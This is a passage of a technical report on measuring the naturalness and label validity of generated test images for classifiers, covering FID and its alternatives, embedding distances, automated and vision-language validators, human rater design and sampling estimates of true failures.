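FID needs many images, usually around 50,000. The covariance matrix for Inception-v3 contains over two million distinct numbers, and Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) note in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that estimating it reliably takes far more than 2,048 images. With *n* generated images, sampling error in the mean alone adds Tr(Σ_g)/n to the expected distance, so this error is a thousand times larger with ten images than with 10,000 from the same source.

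Studies of test generators have overlooked this. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) made random edits to images and used different coverage measures to decide which edits to keep. They then used FID to compare the naturalness of the sets. The CIFAR-10 sets varied greatly in size. Each column below shows the set from one coverage measure.

| Images in the set | 8 | 10 | 52 | 93 | 284 | 889 | 1,458 | 1,817 | 9,380 | 10,000 |
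|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 469 | 415 | 359 | 351 | 279 | 235 | 184 | 177 | 170 | 168 |

FID falls every time the set gets larger. On ImageNet, sets of 6 to 31 images scored between 279 and 372, and sets of about 4,000 or more scored between 99 and 132. The FIDs of the small sets are therefore very weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that some coverage measures lead to unnatural images, though its example pictures suggest that the conclusion is partly true. A fair comparison needs sets of equal size. On CIFAR-10, 10,000 images made with the paper's own coverage measure scored 168, and 10,000 made without any guidance or validity check scored 186.

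The paper also reports the Inception Score, which is high when an ImageNet classifier is confident about each image and predicts many different classes across the set. The score cannot exceed the number of images, so small sets are at a disadvantage here too. Ambiguous images also lower the score, which does not involve a comparison with real data.

### Other criticisms of FID

Researchers who build image generators have also found that a lower FID doesn't always mean more realistic pictures. Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet's real validation images with its training images and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, so by FID their pictures are more realistic than real photographs, yet people can still easily tell the two apart. Yang and colleagues also trained generators to reduce the Fréchet distance directly. One reached an FID of 0.72, but generators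 trained with newer encoders made better-looking pictures with worse FIDs.

FID can also get worse when individual pictures improve. Lee and Kim note that raising either the guidance scale or the number of noise-removal steps in Stable Diffusion v1.5 improves the average picture on an automatic quality score but increases the FID relative to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. To find out why, they split the FID into contributions from separate directions in the embedding space. At 50 steps, one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24 per cent of the FID. It ran from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject, and the generated pictures were closer to the single-subject end. This direction also accounted for about two thirds of the increase in FID from extra steps.

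Generated tests for a pizza classifier are likely to differ from real photographs in composition, because a text-to-image model tends to put one pizza in the middle of the frame. A high FID would then come mainly from this difference, and would be weak evidence that the pizzas themselves look unrealistic. The difference matters if the classifier has to handle cluttered tables, but it isn't a reason to discard the images.

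FID also varies by chance. Dufour and colleagues trained 25 networks with the same recipe and drew ten sets of images from each. The FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining the network changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images did, and they recommend treating differences below about 1.3 per cent as inconclusive. A tester who compares two search methods on one trained generator avoids the variation from retraining, but a proper comparison of a GAN with a diffusion model would require training each several times.

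Dufour and colleagues also summarise earlier criticisms of FID. Resizing or compressing images differently can change FID by as much as the improvements that papers report. FID rates diffusion models worse than people do, which would distort a comparison of generative models like the one by Maryam and colleagues. Matching the mix of classes to the real data improves FID without making any image look better. This is a particular problem for testing, because a set made only from 5s will score badly against all of MNIST even if every 5 is perfect.

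### Replacements for FID

One option is to keep the formula but change the encoder. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) calculates the Fréchet distance from DINOv2's summary vectors, citing evidence that this agrees better with human judgement than FID does. The covariance matrix is also smaller, with about 295,000 distinct numbers. But this distance still assumes normal distributions and is still affected by composition. When Lee and Kim repeated their analysis with DINOv2, the largest direction again ran from cluttered scenes to single subjects and accounted for 14 per cent of the distance.

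Two other replacements, KID and CMMD, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *k* be a function that gives the similarity of two embeddings. Then

MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(g, g′) − 2 × average k(r, g)

where the first two averages run over pairs of different images within the real set and within the generated set, and the last runs over pairs with one image from each. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are on average as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is about zero. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) lists two advantages. MMD doesn't assume normal distributions, and it has an unbiased estimate, one that is correct on average even for small sets. A small set still gives a noisy result, but it doesn't automatically look unnatural. KID originally used Inception-v3, and CMMD uses CLIP.

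None of the replacements is reliable enough to use alone. *Position* (2025) tested measures of realism and diversity on simple sanity checks, with pass criteria set in advance, and every measure failed many of the checks.

### Checking whether one image lies near real images

Density and coverage compare generated images with their nearest real neighbours. Around each real image *x_i*, draw a ball in the embedding space that just reaches its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. With *N* real and *M* generated images, *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) gives density as

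density = (1 / kM) × (number of pairs in which a generated image lies inside a real image's ball)

Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. A single image's score is the number of balls that contain it, divided by *k*.

Suppose each image's embedding is a single number, the real images lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and *k* is 1. The radii are then 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. A generated image at 1.5 lies in the balls around 1 and 2, so it scores 2. Another at 6 lies only in the ball around 10, so it scores 1. The density of the pair is 3/2 = 1.5. Density can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage. The coverage is 3/5, or 60 per cent.

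The image at 6 is three units away from its nearest real neighbour, but it still gets a respectable score because the outlier at 10 has such a large ball. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) describes this problem and proposes clipped versions of both measures. Spaces with many dimensions also have hubs, a few points that are close neighbours of a great many others. According to *GICDM* (2026), generated hubs inflate coverage, and generated images in blind spots get a score of zero. An image that scores zero is therefore worth looking at, but it may still be natural.

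Real images provide a standard for density. A new real image has a k/N chance of landing inside any given ball, so on average it lands inside *k* of the *N* balls, and its expected density is 1 whatever the values of *k* and *N*. Coverage has no such fixed standard, because it depends on the number of images being scored. With *k* = 5 and 10,000 real images, a second set of 10,000 real images would cover about 97 per cent of the first, but a set of 100 would cover only about 5 per cent. Low coverage from 100 test images is therefore not evidence that they are unnatural.

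Rare images also score low on density, and tools such as CIT4DNN look for rare images. If a tester deletes every image with a low score, the remaining tests will resemble the most common images in the classifier's training data.

Duan and colleagues used FID and density to choose the generative model for LATTE. They compared an ordinary VAE with VQ-VAEs that had 128, 256 or 512 codewords, running each model ten times and using *k* = 5 for density. Every VQ-VAE had a lower FID and a higher density than the VAE, and they chose the one with 512 codewords. They add that larger codebooks made reconstruction less stable, although 512 was the largest they tried. Because the two measures agree, the comparison is a reasonable basis for preferring a VQ-VAE, but it doesn't show whether the images kept their labels.

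### Measuring how far an image has moved

LPIPS, which Mzoughi and colleagues used to compare test generators, runs both images through a pretrained network and compares the features at several layers:

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σ_l (1 / N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (f_l,p(x) − f_l,p(x′))‖²

Here f_l,p is the feature vector at position *p* in layer *l*, scaled to length 1, and N_l is the number of positions in that layer. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each entry by its own weight in w_l, which comes from people's judgements of which images look alike. LPIPS compares the same position in both images, so moving an object still affects it. *Distribution-Based Regularization* notes that LPIPS mainly reflects colour and texture, and that a newer measure, DreamSim, also captures layout, pose and content. Repainting a car could therefore give a larger LPIPS distance than a small change of shape that turns a 9 into a 4.

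Whether a high LPIPS is good depends on which images it compares. A low value between a test and its seed means that the edit was small. Merabishvili and colleagues instead averaged LPIPS over pairs of accepted tests of the same class, where a high value means that the tests are varied. Their averages were between 0.14 and 0.25 for MNIST and between 0.34 and 0.42 for CIFAR-10, so an average that is high for MNIST would be low for CIFAR-10.

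These averages also give a rough scale for the results of Mzoughi and colleagues, in which Sinvad's MNIST images were 0.29 from their seeds and DeepHunter's were 0.45. If both studies calculated LPIPS the same way, the edited digits were further from their own seeds than two separately generated digits of the same class usually are from each other, so it would be misleading to call the edits small.

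The other common measure is the cosine distance between DINOv2 embeddings. With φ(x) as the embedding of image *x*,

d(x, x′) = 1 − φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖)

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Perpendicular vectors have a distance of 1. Using this measure means assuming that a vector's direction describes the content and that its length doesn't matter.

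LPIPS and cosine distance apply to individual pairs of images, so a small sample makes their average less precise but doesn't bias it. However, tests made from the same seed are not independent, so a thousand tests from ten seeds give much less information about a generator than a thousand tests from a thousand seeds.

### LATTE's distances

Duan and colleagues used this cosine distance to support their claim that LATTE's images keep their meaning. The table gives the average distance from the seed, followed by the standard deviation.

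| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATTE | 0.112 ± 0.052 | 0.103 ± 0.053 | 0.066 ± 0.046 |
| Sinvad | 0.135 ± 0.056 | 0.124 ± 0.055 | 0.093 ± 0.048 |
| Mimicry | 0.159 ± 0.067 | 0.142 ± 0.060 | 0.114 ± 0.051 |

LATTE has the lowest average distance from the seed on every data set, but the ranges overlap a lot. The size of the standard deviations suggests that they describe individual images. If they do, and the distances are roughly normally distributed, a random LATTE image would be further from its seed than a random Mimicry image is from its own about 25 to 31 per cent of the time.

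Embedding distance and people's labels rank the other two tools differently. Sinvad's images are closer to their seeds than Mimicry's in all three columns. But when Weissl and colleagues asked people to name what they saw, they named the seed's class more often for Mimicry's images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The studies used different settings and the ratings covered few images, so the results don't directly contradict each other. They are still a good reason not to treat a smaller embedding distance as a sign that more labels are correct.

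The distance grows with LATTE's step size. At the default step, three tenths of the way to an image from another class, it averages 0.112 on MNIST and 0.066 on ImageNet. At five tenths it is about 0.29 on MNIST and just under 0.18 on ImageNet. A step 1.67 times as long therefore makes the distance about 2.6 times as large, which could look like a sudden loss of meaning.

Most of this increase follows from how cosine distance relates to angle. For small angles, the distance is roughly proportional to the square of the angle, so if the angle grows in proportion to the step, the distance grows by 1.67², or about 2.8 times. On MNIST, the two average distances correspond to angles of about 27 and 45 degrees, and 45 is almost exactly 1.67 times 27. The images therefore seem to change at a steady rate, and the distances don't show at which step the meaning is lost.

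### Comparing with the distance between real images

A distance of 0.112 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart real images are. If two real 9s are typically 0.10 apart in DINOv2, an edited 9 at 0.112 is about as far from its seed as another real 9 would be, but if they are typically 0.30 apart, the edit is comparatively small. Duan and colleagues don't report the distances between real images, so their figures can be used to rank the three tools but not to establish that any of them made small changes. For the same reason, LATTE's lower figure on ImageNet doesn't show that it changes photographs less than digits.

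The baseline is cheap to calculate, because the images already have labels. Embed about 1,000 real images from each class and scale every vector to length 1. Let m_a be the average of the scaled vectors for class *a*. The average cosine distance between an image of class *a* and an image of class *b* is then

1 − m_a · m_b

For two different images of the same class, with *n* images in the class, it is

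1 − (n‖m_a‖² − 1) / (n − 1)

The second formula leaves out the comparison of each image with itself. If ‖m_a‖² is 0.8 and *n* is 1,000, the average distance within the class is 0.20. Plotting the distances for a few thousand random pairs also shows the spread.

The comparison between classes should use the class most likely to be confused with the seed's class, rather than all the other classes together. Averaging the distances from 9s to every other digit includes easy pairs such as 9 and 6 and hides how close the 9s may be to the 4s. If distances between 9s and 4s overlap heavily with distances between two 9s, no threshold on distance from the seed can separate edits that keep the label from edits that change it.

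It also helps to measure the distance from each seed to its unedited reconstruction. If encoding and decoding a photograph already moves it by 0.05, then a total distance of 0.07 after the edit comes mostly from the generative model's reconstruction.

Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to whole sets of images. They divide the Fréchet distance between generated and training images by the distance between real validation and training images, so that real images score 1 under every encoder. They then average this ratio over six encoders. Their best generator averaged 1.89, although by FID alone it would have ranked ahead of real photographs.

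### Why no distance certifies a label

Exchanging the labels of 1,000 real 4s and 1,000 real 9s makes every label wrong, but it doesn't change the images' Fréchet distance from any reference set, because the formula uses only the images. KID, CMMD, density and coverage don't use labels either.

A test generator can produce the same situation. Suppose it turns 1,000 seeds showing a 9 into perfect 4s, and 1,000 seeds showing a 4 into perfect 9s. The finished set resembles real data as closely as the seeds did. If the classifier labels every image correctly, the generator reports 2,000 false failures, because it expects each image to keep its seed's label. Yuan and colleagues reported an FID of 54 for DeepWalk on ImageNet, compared with 67 to 120 for four pixel editors, and took this as a sign that DeepWalk's images "presumably retain the labels". The lower FID supports the claim that the images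 are more natural, but not that they retain their labels.

Comparing each class separately helps a little. Suppose an embedding maps each image to a single number, with a mean of 0 for real 9s and 1 for real 4s, and a standard deviation of 0.3 for both. If all the images labelled 9 are really 4s, their Fréchet distance from real 9s is 1. The distance falls to 0.33 if half of them are 4s, which a tester would still notice, and to 0.0075 if 5 per cent are, which is easily lost in sampling error. Even a large distance doesn't show which images have wrong labels, and a set of unusual but genuine 9s could produce the same result.

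Distance from the seed can't show that a label is correct either, because an edit as small as opening the loop of a 9 can change the class. Of these measures, the one in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) comes closest to checking a label. It is the similarity between each generated image's embedding and the average DINOv2 embedding of its intended class. If an edited 9 is more similar to the average 4 than to the average 9, someone should check its label. But this uses the encoder as a second classifier, which makes its own mistakes, most often on images near the boundary between two classes.

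### A measuring procedure

The choices below should be made before anyone sees the results, because a different encoder or threshold can change which generator looks best.

1. Choose the encoder. DINOv2 is a sensible default for photographs, with CLIP as a check on whether the ranking depends on the encoder. For each real image, find its nearest real neighbour and count how often the two share a class. If they often don't, the encoder is unsuitable for the task. An encoder trained on the task's own data may then work better, but it shouldn't be the classifier under test.
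2. Choose the reference set. Use real images that the generative model didn't train on, since otherwise a model that copied its training images would get an excellent score. Match the mix of classes to the seeds, and resize every image in the same way.
3. Keep some real images apart as a control. Draw as many of them as there are tests, score them against the reference set, and repeat this with new draws. The spread of these scores shows what completely natural images would get at that sample size.
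4. Match the measure to the sample. Use a Fréchet distance only with tens of thousands of images. With a few hundred, MMD is safer, and with 20 it is better to show the images than to score them as a set.
5. Set a threshold for single images from the control. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images* measures the distance from each generated image to its third nearest real image, and the same calculation works here. If the threshold is the value that 95 per cent of the control images stay below, it flags 5 per cent of real images by design. If it flags 20 per cent of the tests, four times as many are unusual. Look at the flagged images before deleting any, because some may be the rare cases that the tests are meant to find.
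6. Measure the distance from each test to its seed, and show it next to the distance from the seed to its unedited reconstruction, between real images of the same class, and between the seed's class and the likely rival.
7. Report the encoder and its version, the resizing method, the reference set, the number of images and seeds, the value of *k*, and the median and spread of every distance. Give separate figures for all the generated images and for the apparent failures, because the failures may be much less natural than the rest. Report the share of labels that people confirmed as a separate number, and don't combine it with naturalness in a single score.

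## Checking validity and the true label

No distance can certify an edited image's label, so a person or a program has to check the image. These programs range from small validators trained on the classifier's own data to large vision-language models. They all make mistakes, and a tester needs people to judge at least a sample of the images to find out how many.

### Validators based on reconstruction

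The two automated validators in Riccio and Tonella's study each contain a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier. A VAE reconstructs images well if they resemble its training images and badly if they don't, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image doesn't belong to the task. The validators use different criteria for a poor reconstruction.

DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation), which comes from Dola and colleagues, gives each image a fidelity score that is higher for better reconstructions. To set its threshold, it needs a second set of images from outside the task. It scores both sets, tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

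F = 2PR / (P + R)

*P* is the share of accepted images that belong to the task, and *R* is the share of the task's images that DAIV accepts. If DAIV accepts 950 of 1,000 digits and 50 of 1,000 foreign images at some threshold, *P* and *R* are both 0.95, so *F* is also 0.95.

Riccio and Tonella paired each dataset with a foreign set: MNIST with pictures of clothing, house numbers with CIFAR-10, and ImageNet with faces. This choice matters a lot because clothing is so unlike handwriting that many thresholds would probably separate the two almost equally well, yet the exact threshold determines whether a slightly noisy digit passes. DAIV rejected about half of DeepXplore's house-number images because they scored more like CIFAR-10 than like the training data, while the other validator accepted 99 per cent of the same images.

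That validator, SelfOracle, was first built for self-driving cars and needs no foreign images. It measures the reconstruction error of every training image and fits a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long tail on the right. The tester picks a false-alarm rate ε, and SelfOracle finds the threshold *t* at which

P(error > t) = ε

If the errors follow an exponential distribution, the simplest Gamma distribution, the threshold *t* is the mean error times ln(1/ε). With a mean error of 10, the threshold is 46 when the rate ε is 1 per cent and 92 when it is 0.01 per cent. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01 per cent, so SelfOracle should reject only one ordinary image in 10,000. The rate does not measure how many invalid images SelfOracle accepts.

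Neither validator checks the label. A VAE trained on all ten digits can reconstruct both 4s and 9s, so a 9 that has been edited into a clean 4 still passes. This is why all of Sinvad's house numbers passed even though few still showed the seed's class.

### What 78 per cent agreement means

The two validators agreed with the raters on 78 per cent of images, averaged over the data sets and generators. SelfOracle's agreement was about 7 percentage points higher than DAIV's. Riccio and Tonella call the overall agreement a good match, but a program that accepted every image would have agreed with the raters on about 88 per cent, averaged in the same way, because the raters judged most of the images valid.

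The counts behind the percentages are more revealing. They cover only images on which both raters agreed.

| | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid for people | 459 | 296 | 64 |
| – of these, rejected by DAIV | 138 | 78 | 0 |
| – of these, rejected by SelfOracle | 60 | 47 | 0 |
| Invalid for people | 19 | 70 | 6 |
| – of these, accepted by DAIV | 19 | 30 | 6 |
| – of these, accepted by SelfOracle | 19 | 41 | 6 |

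On MNIST, DAIV and SelfOracle rejected only digits that people could read, and both accepted all 19 images that people found meaningless. Most of the wrongly rejected digits came from the pixel editors and often had a grey background. Of the 19 meaningless images, 18 came from DeepXplore, which had made some digits almost entirely black or white. A VAE trained on 60,000 mostly black images can presumably reconstruct a nearly black one easily.

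On ImageNet, the validators accepted everything, including Sinvad's incoherent patchworks, because their VAEs had learned enough small-scale features to reconstruct almost any image.

The validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, did worst on images edited in latent space, where checking validity matters most. The two latent editors, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, together produced 26 images that both raters called invalid (one digit, 21 house numbers and four photographs), and neither validator rejected any of them. The sample is small, but the problem is probably general, because a generative model trained on the classifier's data builds invalid images from the same textures and strokes that the validator's VAE has learned to reconstruct. DAIV and SelfOracle can still flag images that look unlike the training data, but this tests naturalness rather than validity.

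### Training a validator on people's answers

If reconstruction errors don't match people's judgements of validity, a validator can be trained on those judgements directly. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) replaced the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet with one that classifies images as valid or invalid, and trained that layer on Riccio and Tonella's rated images. For ImageNet they collected more ratings, because the original 80 images were too few. They kept 30 per cent of the images for testing and compared DeepNaqqal with existing validators and three vision-language models. The table shows the percentage of images on which each matched people's judgements.

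| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet | Sinvad's ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0 | 85.9 | 96.1 | 77.3 |
| SelfOracle | 83.4 | 75.9 | 93.9 | 76.1 |
| DAIV | 67.7 | 70.1 | 94.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 92.2 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 68.2 | 89.6 | 47.7 |
| LLaVA | 66.7 | 61.0 | 86.7 | 77.3 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment in which DeepNaqqal was trained without any images from Sinvad, as would happen if a tester adopted a new generator.

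Going by the counts from the original study, a validator that accepted every image would score about 96 per cent on MNIST and 81 per cent on SVHN. DeepNaqqal is the only validator in the table that beats these scores, by two points on MNIST and five on SVHN. On Sinvad's photographs, DeepNaqqal and DAIV both score 77.3 per cent. DAIV accepted every ImageNet image in the earlier study, so 77.3 per cent may be the share of valid images. If so, DeepNaqqal did no better there than a validator that accepts every image.

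DeepNaqqal needs few labelled images. With a tenth of the training images, its accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points. But all those images started from a 5 or a pizza, so a tester with seeds from other classes would have to check that it still works. It learned only to tell valid images from invalid ones, so it doesn't check whether an image's class label is correct either.

### Sharing the work between people and a program

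A validator can also ask for help when it is unsure. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, built a tool called HiL-TV that looks at pairs of images, an original and its edited version:

1. People label a first batch of pairs as valid or invalid. HiL-TV trains a small classifier on them, using 13 measures of how much the two images differ.
2. The classifier labels the remaining pairs, and HiL-TV accepts every label whose confidence is above a chosen threshold.
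3. People label a random batch of the pairs that are left. HiL-TV retrains the classifier and returns to step 2 until no pairs remain.

Ghobari and colleagues had two people label photographs of power-grid equipment in South Korea, to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow to imitate Canadian weather. After about three hours of training, the labellers agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The team discarded the images on which the labellers disagreed, about 13 per cent of the collection. Experts then checked whether defects such as a cracked insulator had survived the edit, which the labellers couldn't judge.

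| Data | Overall accuracy | Share labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | 19.5% |
| Power grid | 99% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% |

The accuracy includes the pairs that people labelled, which count as correct, so all the errors are in the pairs HiL-TV labelled itself. In the first row, an overall error of 4 per cent means that about 5 per cent of HiL-TV's own labels were wrong. In the third row, nearly 8 per cent were. These results also come from the best of 720 settings for each data set, chosen with all the answers known, whereas a tester with new data would have to guess the settings.

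For CIFAR-10, Ghobari and colleagues called an edited image valid if people gave it the same label as the original, "car" or "not car". This report calls that label preservation, so the approach can in principle learn to check labels. But the edits changed brightness and contrast or added frost and compression, which damage a picture of a car without turning it into something else. A measure of difference may detect such damage well but still miss a 9 whose loop has opened. *Effort-Optimized, Accuracy-Driven Labelling and Validation of Test Inputs for DL Systems* (Amini, Sabetzadeh and Nejati, 2025), a later paper from the same group, makes accurate labels an explicit goal alongside validity.

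### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models seem suited to replacing raters because they accept questions in plain language. In the DeepNaqqal experiments, each model received a definition of validity and one image, and had to label the image valid or invalid. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made the answers worse, because the models repeated the examples' labels regardless of what the image showed.

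The errors were very uneven. Human raters accepted all the DLFuzz digits they agreed on, despite the faint grain in the images. GPT-5.1 rejected 74 per cent of these digits and GPT-4o rejected 54 per cent. On Sinvad's photographs, GPT-4o agreed with people less than half the time. Newer models may do better, but a tester can't assume that a model that handles ordinary photographs well will also handle damaged digits.

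Checking the label is a separate task. Detect, for example, uses a vision-language model to label its edited faces. *SafeFix* (2025), which generates images to repair a classifier's weak spots, asks two such models whether the object has the intended attribute and whether it belongs to the original class, and keeps the image only if both models answer yes to both questions. The second question names the expected label, so a model that tends to answer yes will let doubtful images through.

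*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) checked a more careful procedure against human judgments. VLTest looks for mistakes in vision-language models by editing the latent codes of photographs, the accompanying text, or both. A different model, Llama-4-Maverick, acts as the judge. It is first given the seed, the seed's correct answer and the edited input, and it either classifies the answer as preserved or changed, classifies the input as invalid, or abstains. It is given the tested model's output only in a second step, when it judges whether that output is correct. This order prevents the output from influencing the judgment of what the right answer is.

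In the main experiment, the judge confirmed 81.7 per cent of 148,314 apparent failures and found that the right answer had changed in 14.8 per cent. When only the image had changed, it confirmed 86 to 92 per cent. Graduate students then labelled a sample of the confirmed failures, and agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 from VLTest's own image edits and 53 of 60 from a version of Sinvad adapted to the same generative model. They also agreed with 85 to 95 per cent of a sample of the judge's rejections.

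These results are much better than those of the vision-language models that judged validity for MNIST and SVHN. Having the seed for comparison probably helped the judge, and a filter had already removed images that strayed far from their seeds. Deciding whether a caption fits a photograph, and the other tasks used, were also familiar tasks for such models. VLTest is good evidence for using a judge on lightly edited photographs, but it doesn't show how well the same judge would work on a digit halfway between a 9 and a 4.

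Agreement can also depend on the question. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the inner workings of diffusion models, a vision-language model and human annotators labelled edited images. The model agreed with an annotator 81 to almost 100 per cent of the time on questions about colour and negation, but 63 per cent of the time on whether an edit had removed a reflection. In one group of 85 images, the model labelled the reflection as removed in 16 and the annotator did so in 44.

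Irrelevant details can change a judge's answers. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, asked thirteen models whether a phrase in a sentence was figurative or literal, and told them to decide from the text alone. Adding a picture that fitted the sentence changed 20.5 per cent of the labels, and adding a misleading picture changed 19.4 per cent. Most of these changes came from the mere presence of a picture rather than from labels moving towards the meaning it showed. A tester who has checked a judge on single images should therefore check it again before showing it the seed as well.

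### What to ask people

Maryam and colleagues used human raters instead of automated validators in their benchmark, because automated validators overlook changed labels. They checked both validity and labels by asking raters which class each image showed. For digits, the options were the ten classes and "not a handwritten digit". A list of all 1,000 ImageNet classes would be too long to use, so raters chose between the expected class, the eight classes the classifier most often returned by mistake, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects".

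The nine named classes improve on the four options in Riccio and Tonella's ImageNet surveys, which named only the expected class and the classifier's answer. With so few choices, a rater can easily guess which answer the survey expects. It is best not to show the seed's label or the classifier's answer at all, and to add an option for "more than one of these fits", with space to say which. Without that option, a rater who sees both a 4 and a 9 has to pick one, and the ambiguity isn't recorded.

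The survey should also include unedited images: real ones, seeds, and seeds that the generative model has encoded and decoded without editing them. If raters name the right class for only 85 per cent of real house numbers, 80 per cent for an edited set is a small drop. The decoded seeds matter because reconstruction alone changed the right answer for 2 to 6 per cent of the sampled photographs, as assessed by VLTest's judge.

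### Screening the raters

Both crowd studies admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95 per cent and relied on one obvious image per survey as an attention check. One check is weak protection, because someone who clicks at random will pass it one time in eleven with eleven options, or one time in four with four.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, describe a stricter procedure. They wanted to know whether people notice edits that are designed to mislead a classifier, so their raters scored images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The screening has three parts:

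- Before the task, raters read five colour-blindness plates. One mistake excludes them.
- They then pick out the modified image in six pairs. Two mistakes exclude them.
- During the task, they meet six hidden checks among 100 ordinary images. Three are badly damaged pictures that anyone should call modified, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Failing two excludes them.

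Someone clicking at random would pass the six hidden checks less than 1 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited gave usable ratings. The tests before the rating task removed 33 people, and the hidden checks removed only five. Fazlija and colleagues recommend paying the people who fail as well, so a tester should budget for them. They put the cost of a full study at about £215.

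They also worked out how many raters such a study needs. They drew random subsets of their raters millions of times and found that 50 people, each rating 50 real and 50 edited images, gave stable average scores. This figure applies to the average of a whole set, not to each image, so a study that needs a label for each image has to plan differently.

To check whether edited images look as real as the originals, Fazlija and colleagues test whether the difference in ratings is demonstrably smaller than 0.2 points. Finding no significant difference wouldn't be enough, because a study with very few raters would find none either. All six attacks they examined failed the test, including three based on diffusion models. The most convincing of these, AdvPP, left a gap of 1.1 points between real and edited images.

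The three diffusion-based methods produced edits with recognisable flaws. DiffAttack left textures unnaturally smooth and garbled any writing in the picture. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed background objects. ACA produced practically a new image, with the main object drawn abstractly and much of the background detail gone. None of these flaws has to change the label. For example, a picture of a pizza on a menu still shows a pizza if the menu's text is garbled. Asking about the class won't reveal such flaws, so testers who care about realism need to ask about it separately.

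The edited images also affected how people rated the real ones. In the studies of AdvPP and ACA, real images scored 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.92 to 1.03 in the other four studies, evidently because raters had become suspicious of all the images. Scores from different surveys are therefore hard to compare unless each survey includes its own real images as a reference.

As a cheap alternative, Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same images, for under $5 per attack. It recognised 89 per cent of DiffAttack's images as modified, but only 61 per cent of ACA's and 29 per cent of AdvPP's. GPT-4o can therefore filter out crude edits, but it misses many of the ones that people also find most convincing.

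### How many raters per image

Suppose each rater judges an image correctly 90 per cent of the time, the only possible answers are valid and invalid, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree on the right answer for 81 per cent of images, agree on the wrong one for 1 per cent, and disagree on 18 per cent. If a third rater settles every disagreement, the majority is right for 97.2 per cent of all images, and no images have to be discarded. Only the disputed images need the third rater, so the average rises from 2 ratings per image to 2.18.

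Two VLTest annotators independently labelled each input and decided on the correct answer before they saw the model's output. A third person resolved disagreements, and an input counted as rejected if no two of the three agreed.

People's mistakes are not really independent, because some images are hard for everyone. For those images, a third opinion produces a majority, but the image is still ambiguous. Keeping the individual answers is worthwhile because it distinguishes 2–1 decisions from unanimous ones.

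### What happens to disputed images

Riccio and Tonella dropped the images their raters disagreed on, which changes the results most where the images are worst. For Sinvad on ImageNet, the raters agreed on only 10 of 20 images and called 6 of those valid, so the reported 60 per cent covers only half the images. The share among all 20 could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if all the disputed images were invalid, to 80 per cent, if they were all valid.

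In the later benchmark, Maryam and colleagues also counted an image as valid only if both raters did, but they divided by all misclassified images, including disputed ones. By that rule, Sinvad's 60 per cent would be 30 per cent. The two studies' validity percentages therefore aren't directly comparable, even though the rating procedure was nearly the same. If a study reports the numbers of valid, invalid and disputed images, readers can calculate either percentage.

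### Estimating the number of true failures

Nobody needs to check every apparent failure to estimate how many are real. Take an invented run that ends with 400 apparent failures. The tester draws 100 of them at random, and raters find that 45 are valid and still show the seed's class. The classifier gave each of them a different label, so these 45 are true failures. The estimate for the whole run is

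400 × 45/100 = 180

and the 95 per cent margin of error is

400 × 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 39

The run therefore contains about 180 true failures of this kind, with an interval of roughly 141 to 219. Because the sample is a quarter of all the failures, a finite population correction would narrow the interval slightly, to between 146 and 214.

The sample of failures has to be random, because the first 100 may come from the seeds that were easiest to push over the boundary, and the 100 most striking are not typical. Several failures from the same seed also tend to share the same fault, which makes the formula's margin too small. Drawing only one failure per seed avoids this but answers a slightly different question, about seeds rather than failures. Duan and colleagues had many tests from each photograph, so they resampled whole photographs instead of single tests when they calculated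 their intervals.

The formula is unreliable near 0 and 100 per cent. Raters found that all 20 ImageNet images from Feature Perturbations had kept their label, and the formula gives this result a margin of zero. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is 83 to 100 per cent. Comparing two generators requires even larger samples. If raters confirm 45 of 100 failures from one generator and 55 of 100 from another, the difference is 10 percentage points with a margin of about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

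An imperfect judge can make the estimate more precise without anyone having to trust it. Suppose a vision-language model sorts the 400 apparent failures into 200 it accepts and 200 it rejects, and people check 50 from each group. They confirm 42 of the accepted images and 3 of the rejected ones. The estimate is

200 × 42/50 + 200 × 3/50 = 168 + 12 = 180

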